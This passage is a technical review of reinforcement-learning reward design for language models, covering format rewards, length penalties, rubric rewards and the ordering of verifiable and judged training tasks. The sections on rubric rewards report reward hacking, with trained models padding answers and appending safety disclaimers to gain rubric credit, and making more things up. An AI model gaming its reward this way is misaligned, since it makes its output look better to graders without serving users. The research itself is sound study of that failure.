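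Training on format alone is a more direct test. Lyu cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which rewarding only the presence of a box raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The prompt could explain why Lyu's own tests showed a near-zero format gain on mathematics. In those tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's default instructions already asked for a box, so the untrained model had little left to learn.

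*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used format-only training as a control for a method that rewards a model's confidence. The method usually did better than the control, but in some cases the control did about as well or slightly better. The same control would be useful for rubric rewards, because comparing only with the untrained model means counting any improvement in formatting as an effect of the rubric.

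### Removing the format reward later

A saturated format reward cancels out, so removing it matters only when a rollout later breaks the format. If the answer check depends on the format, that rollout still loses its correctness reward. If the format rule covers something the answer check ignores, such as tags around the reasoning, nothing discourages the policy from dropping them. Removing the reward would also end the heavy penalty that decoupled normalisation gives to a single formatting mistake in a large group.

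There seems to be no published test of removing a format reward after it saturates. The closest evidence comes from *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to update summaries and phases out an auxiliary reward for informative, well-grounded ones. Accuracy on its research-paper test was 54.4% with the task reward alone and 57.1% with a constant auxiliary reward. Phasing the auxiliary reward out between 45% and 60% of the way through training raised accuracy to 66.4%, while starting earlier or later gave about 61%. According to the paper, the auxiliary reward guides early exploration but later biases the policy towards the critic that scores the summaries. A format rule has no such critic, and a saturated format reward has little influence left to remove, so a similar gain from removing one would be surprising.

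## Length penalties alongside correctness and rubric rewards

A program can apply a length penalty, like a format check, without checking whether the answer is right. But a length penalty is more likely than a format check to reduce accuracy. Putting an answer in a box is easy for a model, whereas hard problems often need long reasoning, so a reward for short responses can conflict with the correctness reward. Rubric rewards tend to favor longer responses, which have room to meet more criteria.

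### Forms of the penalty

The simplest rule sets a fixed limit. In their mathematics experiments with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, Liu and colleagues used 4,000 tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y| \le 4000 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here |y| is the response's length in tokens. A response of 4,001 tokens loses the whole reward, and shortening a response that is already within the limit does not increase its reward.

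A linear ramp avoids the sudden drop. The overlong term in Vero falls from 0 to −1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the limit. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, start their penalty at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and increase it until the reward reaches 0 at 16,000. One way to write such a rule is

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \cdot \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{16000 - |y|}{8000}\right)\right)$$

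so that a response with 12,000 tokens of reasoning keeps half its reward.

A third form penalizes every token. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* adds a weighted term equal to 1 − |y|/L, where |y| is the response length and L is a reference length. The 1 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the penalty per token matters.

The fourth form compares each correct response with the other correct responses to the same problem. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, standardise the lengths of the correct responses and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

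$$z_i = \frac{|y_i| - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}, \qquad r_i^{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

where μ_C and σ_C are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths. The recipe subtracts a multiple of this number, so unusually long solutions lose the most. A solution of 5,000 tokens counts as long if the others took 3,000 and as short if they took 8,000. But the standardisation ignores how large the differences are. If a group has only two correct solutions, they get the same two scores whether their lengths differ by 10 tokens or 5,000.

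A recipe can also pay a length reward only on correct answers, just as some recipes gate rubric credit. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and long reasoning helps, so that three of the correct answers exceed a fixed limit and three of the wrong ones stay within it. At equal weight, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Number | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
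|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 1 | +2.00 | +1.98 |
| Correct, over the limit | 3 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 3 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, over the limit | 1 | −2.00 | −0.90 |

If any short answer can earn the length reward, a long correct answer and a short wrong one receive the same total reward. If only correct answers can earn it, training reinforces the long correct answers and discourages the short wrong ones.

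### The model learns to be short first

Liu and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. Training ran for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and a maximum response length of 8,000 tokens. Each response received two rewards of 0 or 1, one for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

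With the 1.5B model, correctness fell under both GRPO and GDPO as the length reward rose to its maximum, which it reached within about 100 steps. Correctness then recovered under both methods, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, the GRPO run's correctness began to decline again and its longest responses grew sharply, while the GDPO run kept improving on both measures.

The final models still did worse on AIME than the untrained ones. GRPO lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1% and the 4B model's from 63.7% to 54.6%, while GDPO lowered them to 29.4% and 56.9%. The tests allowed 32,000 tokens, so a cutoff during testing cannot explain the loss. Most scores on the other four benchmarks held steady or rose. The untrained models exceeded 4,000 tokens most often on AIME, so there was more reasoning to cut there than on the other benchmarks.

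Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whichever method trains it. "Easier" here has to mean quicker to learn, because the untrained 7B model earned the length reward much less often than the correctness reward. It answered 55.4% of AIME attempts correctly but kept only 14.4% of them within 4,000 tokens. A policy can learn to stop early within a few updates, whereas learning to solve harder problems takes longer.

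GRPO's rescaling probably helps the policy learn to satisfy the length reward before it learns correctness. If all the answers in a group are wrong, length is the only reward that varies, so it determines the whole update, however small its weight. Once nearly every response fits the limit, the length reward stops varying and correctness determines the updates, but by then the policy has learned to reason less. The order can differ on other tasks, as *SAW* found for correctness and format in tool calling.

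### Changing the weight and adding the gate

For the 7B model, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of length reward at four weights. The table gives AIME accuracy and the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens. Before training, the figures were 55.4% and 85.6%, respectively.

| Length reward paid on | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
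| Any answer | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Any answer | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Any answer | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Any answer | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| Correct answers only | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Correct answers only | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

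Without the gate, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit. Accuracy under GRPO rose by 3.1 points as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, but no ungated version matched the untrained model.

With the length weight at 1, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, 2.3 points above the untrained model. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Correctness dipped only slightly early in training and then recovered. Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model, and 29.2% of responses exceeded the length limit.

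The gate improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The table reports one result per setting, and the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so one-point differences between weights mean little.

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO fails to turn the looser length constraint into higher accuracy. Their claim holds at a weight of 1, but at the three lower weights GRPO also beat the untrained model and came within 1.2 points of GDPO. GDPO outperformed GRPO more clearly at keeping responses short. In the earlier group of eight, the short correct answer gets 3.7 times the advantage of a long correct one under GRPO and 5.9 times under GDPO, which fits GDPO's lower share of overlong responses.

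The weight reportedly also works more predictably once the gate is in place. Under GRPO, the share of overlong responses rose steadily as the weight fell. But under GDPO, almost all of the increase came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, so a team could not rely on it for fine adjustments.

For programming tasks, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test. Programs that passed only some tests received partial credit for correctness but no length reward.

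### Diluted baselines and hard problems

Even a penalty that applies only to correct answers can go wrong when a recipe adds it to the correctness reward. Peng and colleagues analyse this common version:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma|y_i| & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where γ is the cost per token. If n of the G answers are correct and their average length is L̄_C, subtracting the group mean gives a correct answer the advantage

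$$A_i = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(|y_i| - \frac{n}{G}\bar L_C\right)$$

The first term is the advantage without a penalty. The second should compare the answer's length with the average length of correct answers, but it uses only the fraction n/G of that average, because the wrong answers receive no length penalty and so lower the baseline. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline.

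Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. The diluted baseline is 1,000 tokens, while the correct answers average 4,000. The shorter correct answer's advantage therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.55. With the 4,000-token average as the baseline, it would have risen to 0.85.

This fault matters less in ordinary GRPO than in Peng and colleagues' derivation, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Dilution mainly shrinks the gap between correct and wrong answers, and the division restores it. In the example, GRPO's final advantages are +2.08 and +1.32 for the two correct answers and −0.57 for the wrong ones. Without a length penalty, they would be +1.73 for both correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones, so the correct answers keep almost the same average advantage.

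The second fault is that a fixed penalty does not adjust to the difficulty of the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 1,683 tokens on the primary-school problems of GSM8K and 12,158 on AIME 2025. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of average length would lose 0.17 on GSM8K and 1.22 on AIME, where it would score lower than a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues add that a penalty mild enough for hard problems will be too weak to remove padding on easy ones.

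Their own results contradict that last point. GRPO with a linear penalty shortened GSM8K answers from 1,683 tokens to 421 and lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1%. For a second model, DeepScaleR, length fell from 1,700 to 224 tokens and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, the two models' responses shortened by only 16% and 22%. The penalty was strongest on easy problems, as expected from GRPO's rescaling. When every answer in a group is correct, length alone determines the advantages, and γ cancels out.

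The proposed remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates correctness and length separately.

1. The correctness advantage is the rollout's score minus the average score of the other rollouts.
2. For a correct rollout, the length advantage is its length score from the relative formula minus the average for the other correct rollouts. Wrong rollouts get 0.
3. DDCA multiplies the length advantage by the share of rollouts that are correct, so the penalty is weak on hard problems and strong on easy ones.
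4. It subtracts a fixed multiple β of the length advantage from the correctness advantage.

With β at 0.3, the two correct answers in the example get 0.89 and 0.82, compared with 0.86 each without the length term. DDCA does not divide by the standard deviation, so small weights keep their effect.

Peng and colleagues trained both models on 2,470 competition problems. The table averages accuracy and length over four benchmarks.

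| Training | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR 1.5B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| Correctness only | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Linear penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| Fixed 4,000-token limit (ThinkPrune) | 66.7% | 4,590 | 72.1% | 3,824 |
| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

DDCA saved nearly as many tokens as the linear penalty and was about four points more accurate. The two methods also use different advantage formulas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either fault.

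An ablation on the DeepSeek-R1 model supports the difficulty argument more than the dilution argument. Without the adjustment for the share of correct rollouts, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When the length comparison included wrong answers, accuracy fell only to 25.4%, and on the easier MATH-500 it rose from 86.2% to 86.5%. Including wrong answers also lengthened the average AIME response from 9,616 to 11,111 tokens. If dilution over-penalises correct answers, responses should have become shorter. Peng and colleagues say that dilution weakened the pressure to be brief, which is hard to reconcile with their derivation.

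### Longer responses under rubric rewards

A rubric mostly lists things a response should contain, so adding text is an obvious way to cover more of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a rubric reward and no length penalty. With the stronger of their two training judges, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench, whose rubrics they had not used in training, it grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

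They then followed 500 prompts through eight checkpoints and compared each response with the average for the same prompt, so that differences between prompts could not create a correlation between length and score. Length had a correlation of 0.53 with the score on criteria that require something to be present, which carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. The correlation was almost exactly zero for criteria that require the response to avoid errors or unwanted content. Among individual categories, the correlation was strongest, at 0.42, for safety disclaimers, which a model can append to almost any medical answer.

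Mahmoud and colleagues state that these correlations do not establish a cause. Training might have made responses both longer and better at meeting the criteria, without the extra length itself raising the scores. A run with a length limit, or with more weight on criteria about what to avoid, would test this better, and they suggest reweighting as a next step.

The choice of judge also seems to affect response length. Medical responses became 4.1 times as long with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. Science responses became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run. The rubrics were the same within each subject, so the difference may be because the weaker judge more readily gave credit for loosely related text, a problem the team studied separately with a panel of other judges.

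### Limiting length under a rubric

A length penalty can shorten these responses, but it may remove reasoning that the task needs. Wu, Xiao and colleagues tested a length penalty on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn rules or facts from a long document and apply them. A response passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. They first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to imitate a larger model, then used reinforcement learning with the share of criteria met as the reward and no separate answer check.

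The trained model reasoned for longer and failed more of the criteria against making things up. The researchers suspected reward hacking and tried two changes to the reward. One was the ramp from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the other averaged the share of criteria met with a reward of 1 given only for meeting all of them.

| Version | CL-bench score | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
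|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.80 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Rubric reward | 24.60 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Rubric reward and length penalty | 20.91 | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Rubric reward and reward for a perfect response | 22.80 | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The penalty cut the median reasoning length from 10,481 tokens to 4,012 and lowered the score from 24.60 to 20.91, below the score before reinforcement learning. With 1,899 tasks, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the 3.7-point loss against the unpenalised run is fairly convincing, but the 1.9-point loss against the starting model could be due to chance.

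The penalised model's median response fell to 4,000 tokens, even though the penalty applied only above 8,000. The policy may have learned to write more briefly on every task to keep its longest responses under the threshold. A higher threshold might have done less harm, but the experiment tested only one.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the penalty hurts tasks that need many reasoning steps. The fourth version reasoned for even longer than the ordinary rubric run but scored no better than the starting model, so longer reasoning does not always go with higher quality.

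In the audio study, response length collapsed under an answer-only reward and kept growing under a rubric with no length penalty. It stabilized under the complete recipe, which rewards correct answers, format, rubric criteria and brevity together.

The length penalty per token explains how such a balance can arise. Suppose the rubric and length terms have equal weight, the reference length L is 1,000 tokens, and a criterion carries a tenth of the rubric weight. Meeting that criterion adds 0.1 to the reward, and each extra token subtracts 0.001, so extra text raises the reward only if it meets the criterion in fewer than 100 tokens. A larger L or a smaller length weight would raise that limit. The audio recipe also applies its length term to wrong answers, so a short wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a long one with the same rubric score.

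## Training on verifiable and judged tasks together or in stages

A general-purpose model has to solve problems that a program can check, and also handle requests such as advice or creative writing, which need a judge or a reward model. A team can mix both kinds of prompt in one run (joint training) or train on one kind and then the other (staged training). DeepSeek-R1's training combined the two approaches, adding preference rewards only near the end of the last run. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether joint or staged training works better, and on which kind of task should come first in staged training.

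### Changing the reward while keeping the prompts

Training on mathematics with an answer check differs from training on chat with a reward model in both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same optimiser for 60 rounds of 1,024 responses.

The prompts came from three collections: competition mathematics, web questions (mostly on science and engineering) and open-ended chat. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a small language model compared answers to the web questions with reference answers. The alternative to these checks was a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores answers without a reference answer. None of the runs used a rubric.

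Yin and colleagues trained with PPO, using one response per prompt. Because PPO does not put different prompts' rewards on a common scale, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the two runs that combined the reward model with a verifier. They report no other divisor, so these runs test only one balance between the rewards.

The AIME scores below are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the tested model's win rate. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for response length.

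| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
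| Half web with verifier, half chat with reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

In training on mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model made little difference. MATH500 fell by 1.0 point and AIME by 1.8, while AlpacaEval rose by 4.4 and Arena-Hard by 1.6. On web prompts, the same replacement raised AlpacaEval by 12.7 points and Arena-Hard by 7.8, and no mathematics score moved by more than 1.5. The clearest drop was in programming, where the runs trained with the reward model scored 3.5 and 6.1 points lower than those trained with the verifier on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

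Training on chat alone raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer check, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Better formatting does not explain the gain, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 20.0%, and answers with sound reasoning but the wrong format were rare even before training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, since training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4.

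The verifier improved chat performance much less. Even General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers trained on 46 times as many web prompts with the same kind of verifier, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The reward model's advantage in chat held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it held by a smaller margin when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses.

Accuracy eventually collapsed when Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify mathematics with a reward model alone, so a reward model may not be a safe replacement for an answer check in a long training run.

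### What mixing costs

The most direct test of mixed rewards compares the two runs that drew half their prompts from mathematics and half from chat. Scoring the mathematics half with the verifier instead of the reward model raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 and the AIME score from 12.9 to 14.1, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.0 to 46.5 and hardly changed the Arena-Hard score.

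The gains in mathematics could be chance. Yin and colleagues twice trained the version that used only the reward model, and the other run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, close to or above the results with the verifier. Its AlpacaEval score was 52.5, so the drop to 46.5 is larger than the difference between the two runs.

Both mixed runs scored well below the 61.2 that training on chat alone achieved on AlpacaEval. They also had only half as much chat training, which could account for the whole difference without any interference from mathematics. Over 60 rounds, they trained on about 30,700 chat responses. A separate run on 3,000 chat prompts trained on the same number of responses in 30 rounds and scored 46.4, almost exactly the score of the mixed run that combined the verifier with the reward model.

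The score of 61.2 may also overstate the benefit of training on chat alone. The same run scored only 45.1 two thirds of the way through, and runs with two smaller reward models finished at 54.0 and 53.5. On Arena-Hard, chat alone led the two runs with mathematics by about 3 points, which is probably a better estimate of how much mixing in mathematics lowers chat performance.

### Verifier first or reward model first

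Yin and colleagues also trained in stages. Each stage had 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds, and the second started from the final model of the first.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
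| Chat, reward model | Web, verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training with the verifier first gave higher MATH500 and AIME scores in both pairs, and training with the reward model first gave the higher AlpacaEval score. Each model did relatively better at whatever it had trained on first, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem, since forgetting should have favored the most recent stage.

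Training in stages caused some forgetting. A mathematics stage after chat lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2, while a web stage lowered it only to 60.4. In the reverse order, MATH500 rose from 79.8 to 83.2 during the chat stage. The model trained on mathematics first never reached the AlpacaEval score of a model trained on chat alone from the start, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard. Whether starting with mathematics hurts chat performance therefore depends on the benchmark.

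The 83.2 is the highest MATH500 score in the study, but the staged models had twice as much training as the others. The study has no mixed run of 120 rounds, so the higher score could come from the stages or the extra training. Small differences between orders may also be noise, because two runs of the same recipe differed by 2.0 points on MATH500.

### Ordering tasks by how easily the model forgets them

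Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, chose the order of training tasks based on measurements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and creative writing. Programs checked everything except the writing, which GPT-4.1-mini compared with a reference response without using a list of criteria for each prompt. The policy earned 1 for a better response, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one.

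The method first trains a separate model on each task and tests it on all the others. For task k, it then adds up the changes caused by training on every other task i:

$$F_k = \sum_{i \neq k} \log \frac{\text{accuracy on } k \text{ after training on } i}{\text{accuracy on } k \text{ before training}}$$

A strongly negative F means that training on other tasks tends to damage performance on the task, so the task should be trained late. With the published test scores, F is about +0.06 for programming, −0.01 for mathematics, −0.11 for general knowledge and −0.20 for writing. The recipe trained on them in that order, from highest F to lowest.

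The same measurements can be used to predict final accuracy. The prediction starts with a task's accuracy after its own stage and applies the proportional change that each later task caused on its own. For example, accuracy on general knowledge was 51.3% after training on that task alone, and training on writing alone raised general knowledge accuracy by about 1% in relative terms. The predicted accuracy after a later writing stage is therefore 51.9%, and the actual accuracy was 52.2%.

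| Task | Scored by | Before training | Joint training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer check | 55.5 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| General knowledge | Answer check | 41.5 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Programming | Tests | 29.6 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Creative writing | Judge | 74.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

The reported 6.2% gain is relative: the average score was 54.7 with joint training and 58.1 with staged training. More than half of the improvement in mathematics came from AMC 2023, one of six tests. Staged training scored 70.0 on it, while joint training scored 51.0, which was lower than the untrained model's score.

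The experiment provides little evidence on whether judged tasks should have their own stage. Writing, the only judged task, gained 1.2 points from staging, which is within the reported variation between evaluations. The most serious forgetting happened between checkable tasks. Li and colleagues tried two other orders that started with general knowledge, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions finished at 39.0% and 36.3%, lower than before training.

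The measurements also gave only weak support for training on writing last. On validation data, the order predicted to work best put writing second, though its predicted lead over the recipe's order was small. Li and colleagues rejected that order because of their findings about entropy.

### Forgetting, rigidity and entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with low entropy gives similar responses each time. In Omni-Thinker's experiments, training on mathematics and programming lowered entropy on every task, while training on creative writing raised it. Li and colleagues argue that creative writing benefits when earlier training on other tasks has lowered entropy, and that factual questions suffer when training on writing has raised it.

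They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens. Training on general knowledge at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 13.9%. Training on writing at 0.1 instead of 1.0 raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5. The experiment shows that randomness affects the tasks differently, although changing the temperature is only a stand-in for an earlier training stage.

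Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found the same changes in entropy but recommended the opposite order. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a version of GRPO, making two passes through each task's data. They scored mathematics with an answer check and chat with the same reward model Yin and colleagues used.

| Training | Qwen mathematics | Qwen chat | Llama mathematics | Llama chat |
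|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Both mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Both mixed, with gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Each figure is an average of three benchmarks. The chat average can be negative because one of them, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100.

Cai and colleagues identify two problems with staged training. The first is forgetting, where the model gets worse at the earlier task. Qwen scored 47.9 on chat after training on chat alone, but 41.0 after a mathematics stage followed. The second is rigidity, where the model gains less on the later task. Qwen reached only 38.3 on chat when it trained on mathematics first, 9.6 points below the chat-only model. Training on chat first lowered the mathematics score by only 0.9 points.

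They attribute rigidity to the mathematics stage lowering entropy, which makes the policy try a narrower range of chat responses and learn less from the reward model. A chat stage has the opposite effect and lets the policy explore more solutions in mathematics. They therefore recommend training first on tasks that keep entropy high.

Yin and colleagues did not measure entropy, but rigidity could also explain why their models did worse on AlpacaEval when trained on chat last. The recommendation fails for Llama, for which forgetting did far more damage than rigidity. Llama's chat average was −0.1 after training on chat and then mathematics, compared with 31.0 in the reverse order, and it scored lower on all three chat benchmarks.

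Adding a third stage made forgetting worse for Qwen. Training it on program-checkable instructions after chat and mathematics lowered its chat average from 41.0 to 31.5 but left mathematics almost unchanged. A later stage can also lower scores on checkable tasks. In *ACLArena*, one cut the AIME score from 23.33 to 6.04.

### Removing conflicts from joint training

In joint training, mathematics and chat can push the same parameters in opposite directions. Cai and colleagues measured this by calculating a separate gradient, or proposed update, for each task. The two gradients often conflicted, meaning that their dot product was negative. When this happens, gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

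$$g_{\text{maths}}' = g_{\text{maths}} - \frac{g_{\text{maths}} \cdot g_{\text{chat}}}{\lVert g_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{chat}}$$

The chat gradient gets the same treatment, and the optimiser uses the sum of the two.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for mathematics and (−1, 1) for chat. Their sum is (1, 1), and a small step in that direction improves mathematics but leaves chat essentially unchanged. Gradient surgery changes the two gradients to (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a small step along their sum, (1, 2), improves both tasks.

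Modular Gradient Surgery makes this correction separately in each part of the network, such as one attention layer, so a conflict in one part does not change the update elsewhere. Compared with plain mixing, the method raised the average over all benchmarks by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen. Within the two training tasks, nearly all of the gain came from chat. Mathematics scores rose by 1.1 points for Qwen and fell by 0.6 for Llama.

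The correction took about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run, but it needs extra memory to store each task's gradient. It acts on gradients after GRPO has rescaled the rewards, so it addresses a different problem from scale mismatch.

### When every task has a checkable answer

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and pattern-finding tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They used no judge. Their main measure was worst-task accuracy, the lowest score among the nine resulting tasks.

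Their method gives more training to tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. It also draws extra prompts from tasks that produce many groups with identical rewards, so that each task keeps its intended share of the useful groups.

Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on families of puzzles one at a time, for 240 steps each, and found that the results depended on the order and that the model tended to forget earlier families. The best staged run reached 41.1% accuracy on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for their adaptive weighting method, which trains on the families together. This is stronger evidence for the weighting method than for joint training in general. The method beat ordinary joint training with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups with identical rewards, by about 6 points, so ordinary joint training scored roughly 40%, about the same as the best staged run.

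Judged prompts produce fewer groups with identical rewards than checkable prompts do, so mixing the two should distort each task's share of the batch further. Suppose a batch contains 100 mathematics groups and 100 chat groups, and the recipe discards any group whose rewards are all identical. If it discards 80 mathematics groups and 10 chat groups, mathematics makes up 20 of the remaining 110 groups, or 18%, instead of the specified 50%.

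The sampler could correct that imbalance. The rule for choosing task weights is harder to apply to judged tasks, because it compares average rewards across tasks. An average of 0.6 from an answer check means 60% of answers are correct, while 0.6 from a judge has no fixed meaning. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks without checkable answers.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Verifiable tasks | Judged tasks | Order that did better |
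|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, web questions | Chat, scored by a reward model | Verifiable first on MATH500 and AIME; chat first on AlpacaEval |
| Omni-Thinker, Li and colleagues | Mathematics, programming, general knowledge | Creative writing, compared with a reference by a judge | Writing last |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics; instruction following in some runs | Chat, scored by a reward model | Chat first for Qwen; mathematics first for Llama |
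| Ramesh and colleagues | Arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles | None | Depended on the order of the puzzles |

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the tasks overlap. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so a mathematics stage also taught the model much of what it needed for chat. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen scored only 4.4 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics alone. The studies used different starting models, prompts and judges, but the contrast suggests that how well mathematics training prepares a model for chat depends on the recipe.

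Stage length also matters. When Qwen had four passes of chat training followed by two of mathematics, it kept a chat average of 47.2. Doubling the mathematics stage to four passes lowered the chat average to 40.3 and the mathematics score from 61.6 to 60.0. An experiment with a short second stage may therefore show little forgetting even if a longer stage would cause a lot. Teams can avoid some of the loss by testing the model on both tasks throughout the second stage and stopping when its score on the first begins to fall.

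The rewards used within a stage can also affect the result. In preliminary runs, Cai and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics with only a correctness reward lost much of its mathematical ability during the later chat stage. When the model earned credit only for answers in a strict format, its initial score was lower, but its performance continued to improve in the chat stage. Apparent effects of task order may therefore be partly due to the format of the model's reasoning in the first stage.

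Model size is a less convincing explanation. All of these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the studies varied size while keeping the model family and the stages the same. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size but did better with opposite training orders. The models' earlier training may matter more.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of joint and staged training. In Cai and colleagues' Qwen runs, plain mixing scored 47.1 on WildBench, against 35.7 and 36.0 for the staged models, but it scored 26.2 on AlpacaEval, against their 35.4 and 46.8. Worst-task accuracy differs from these scores too, because it ignores improvements in every task except the weakest.

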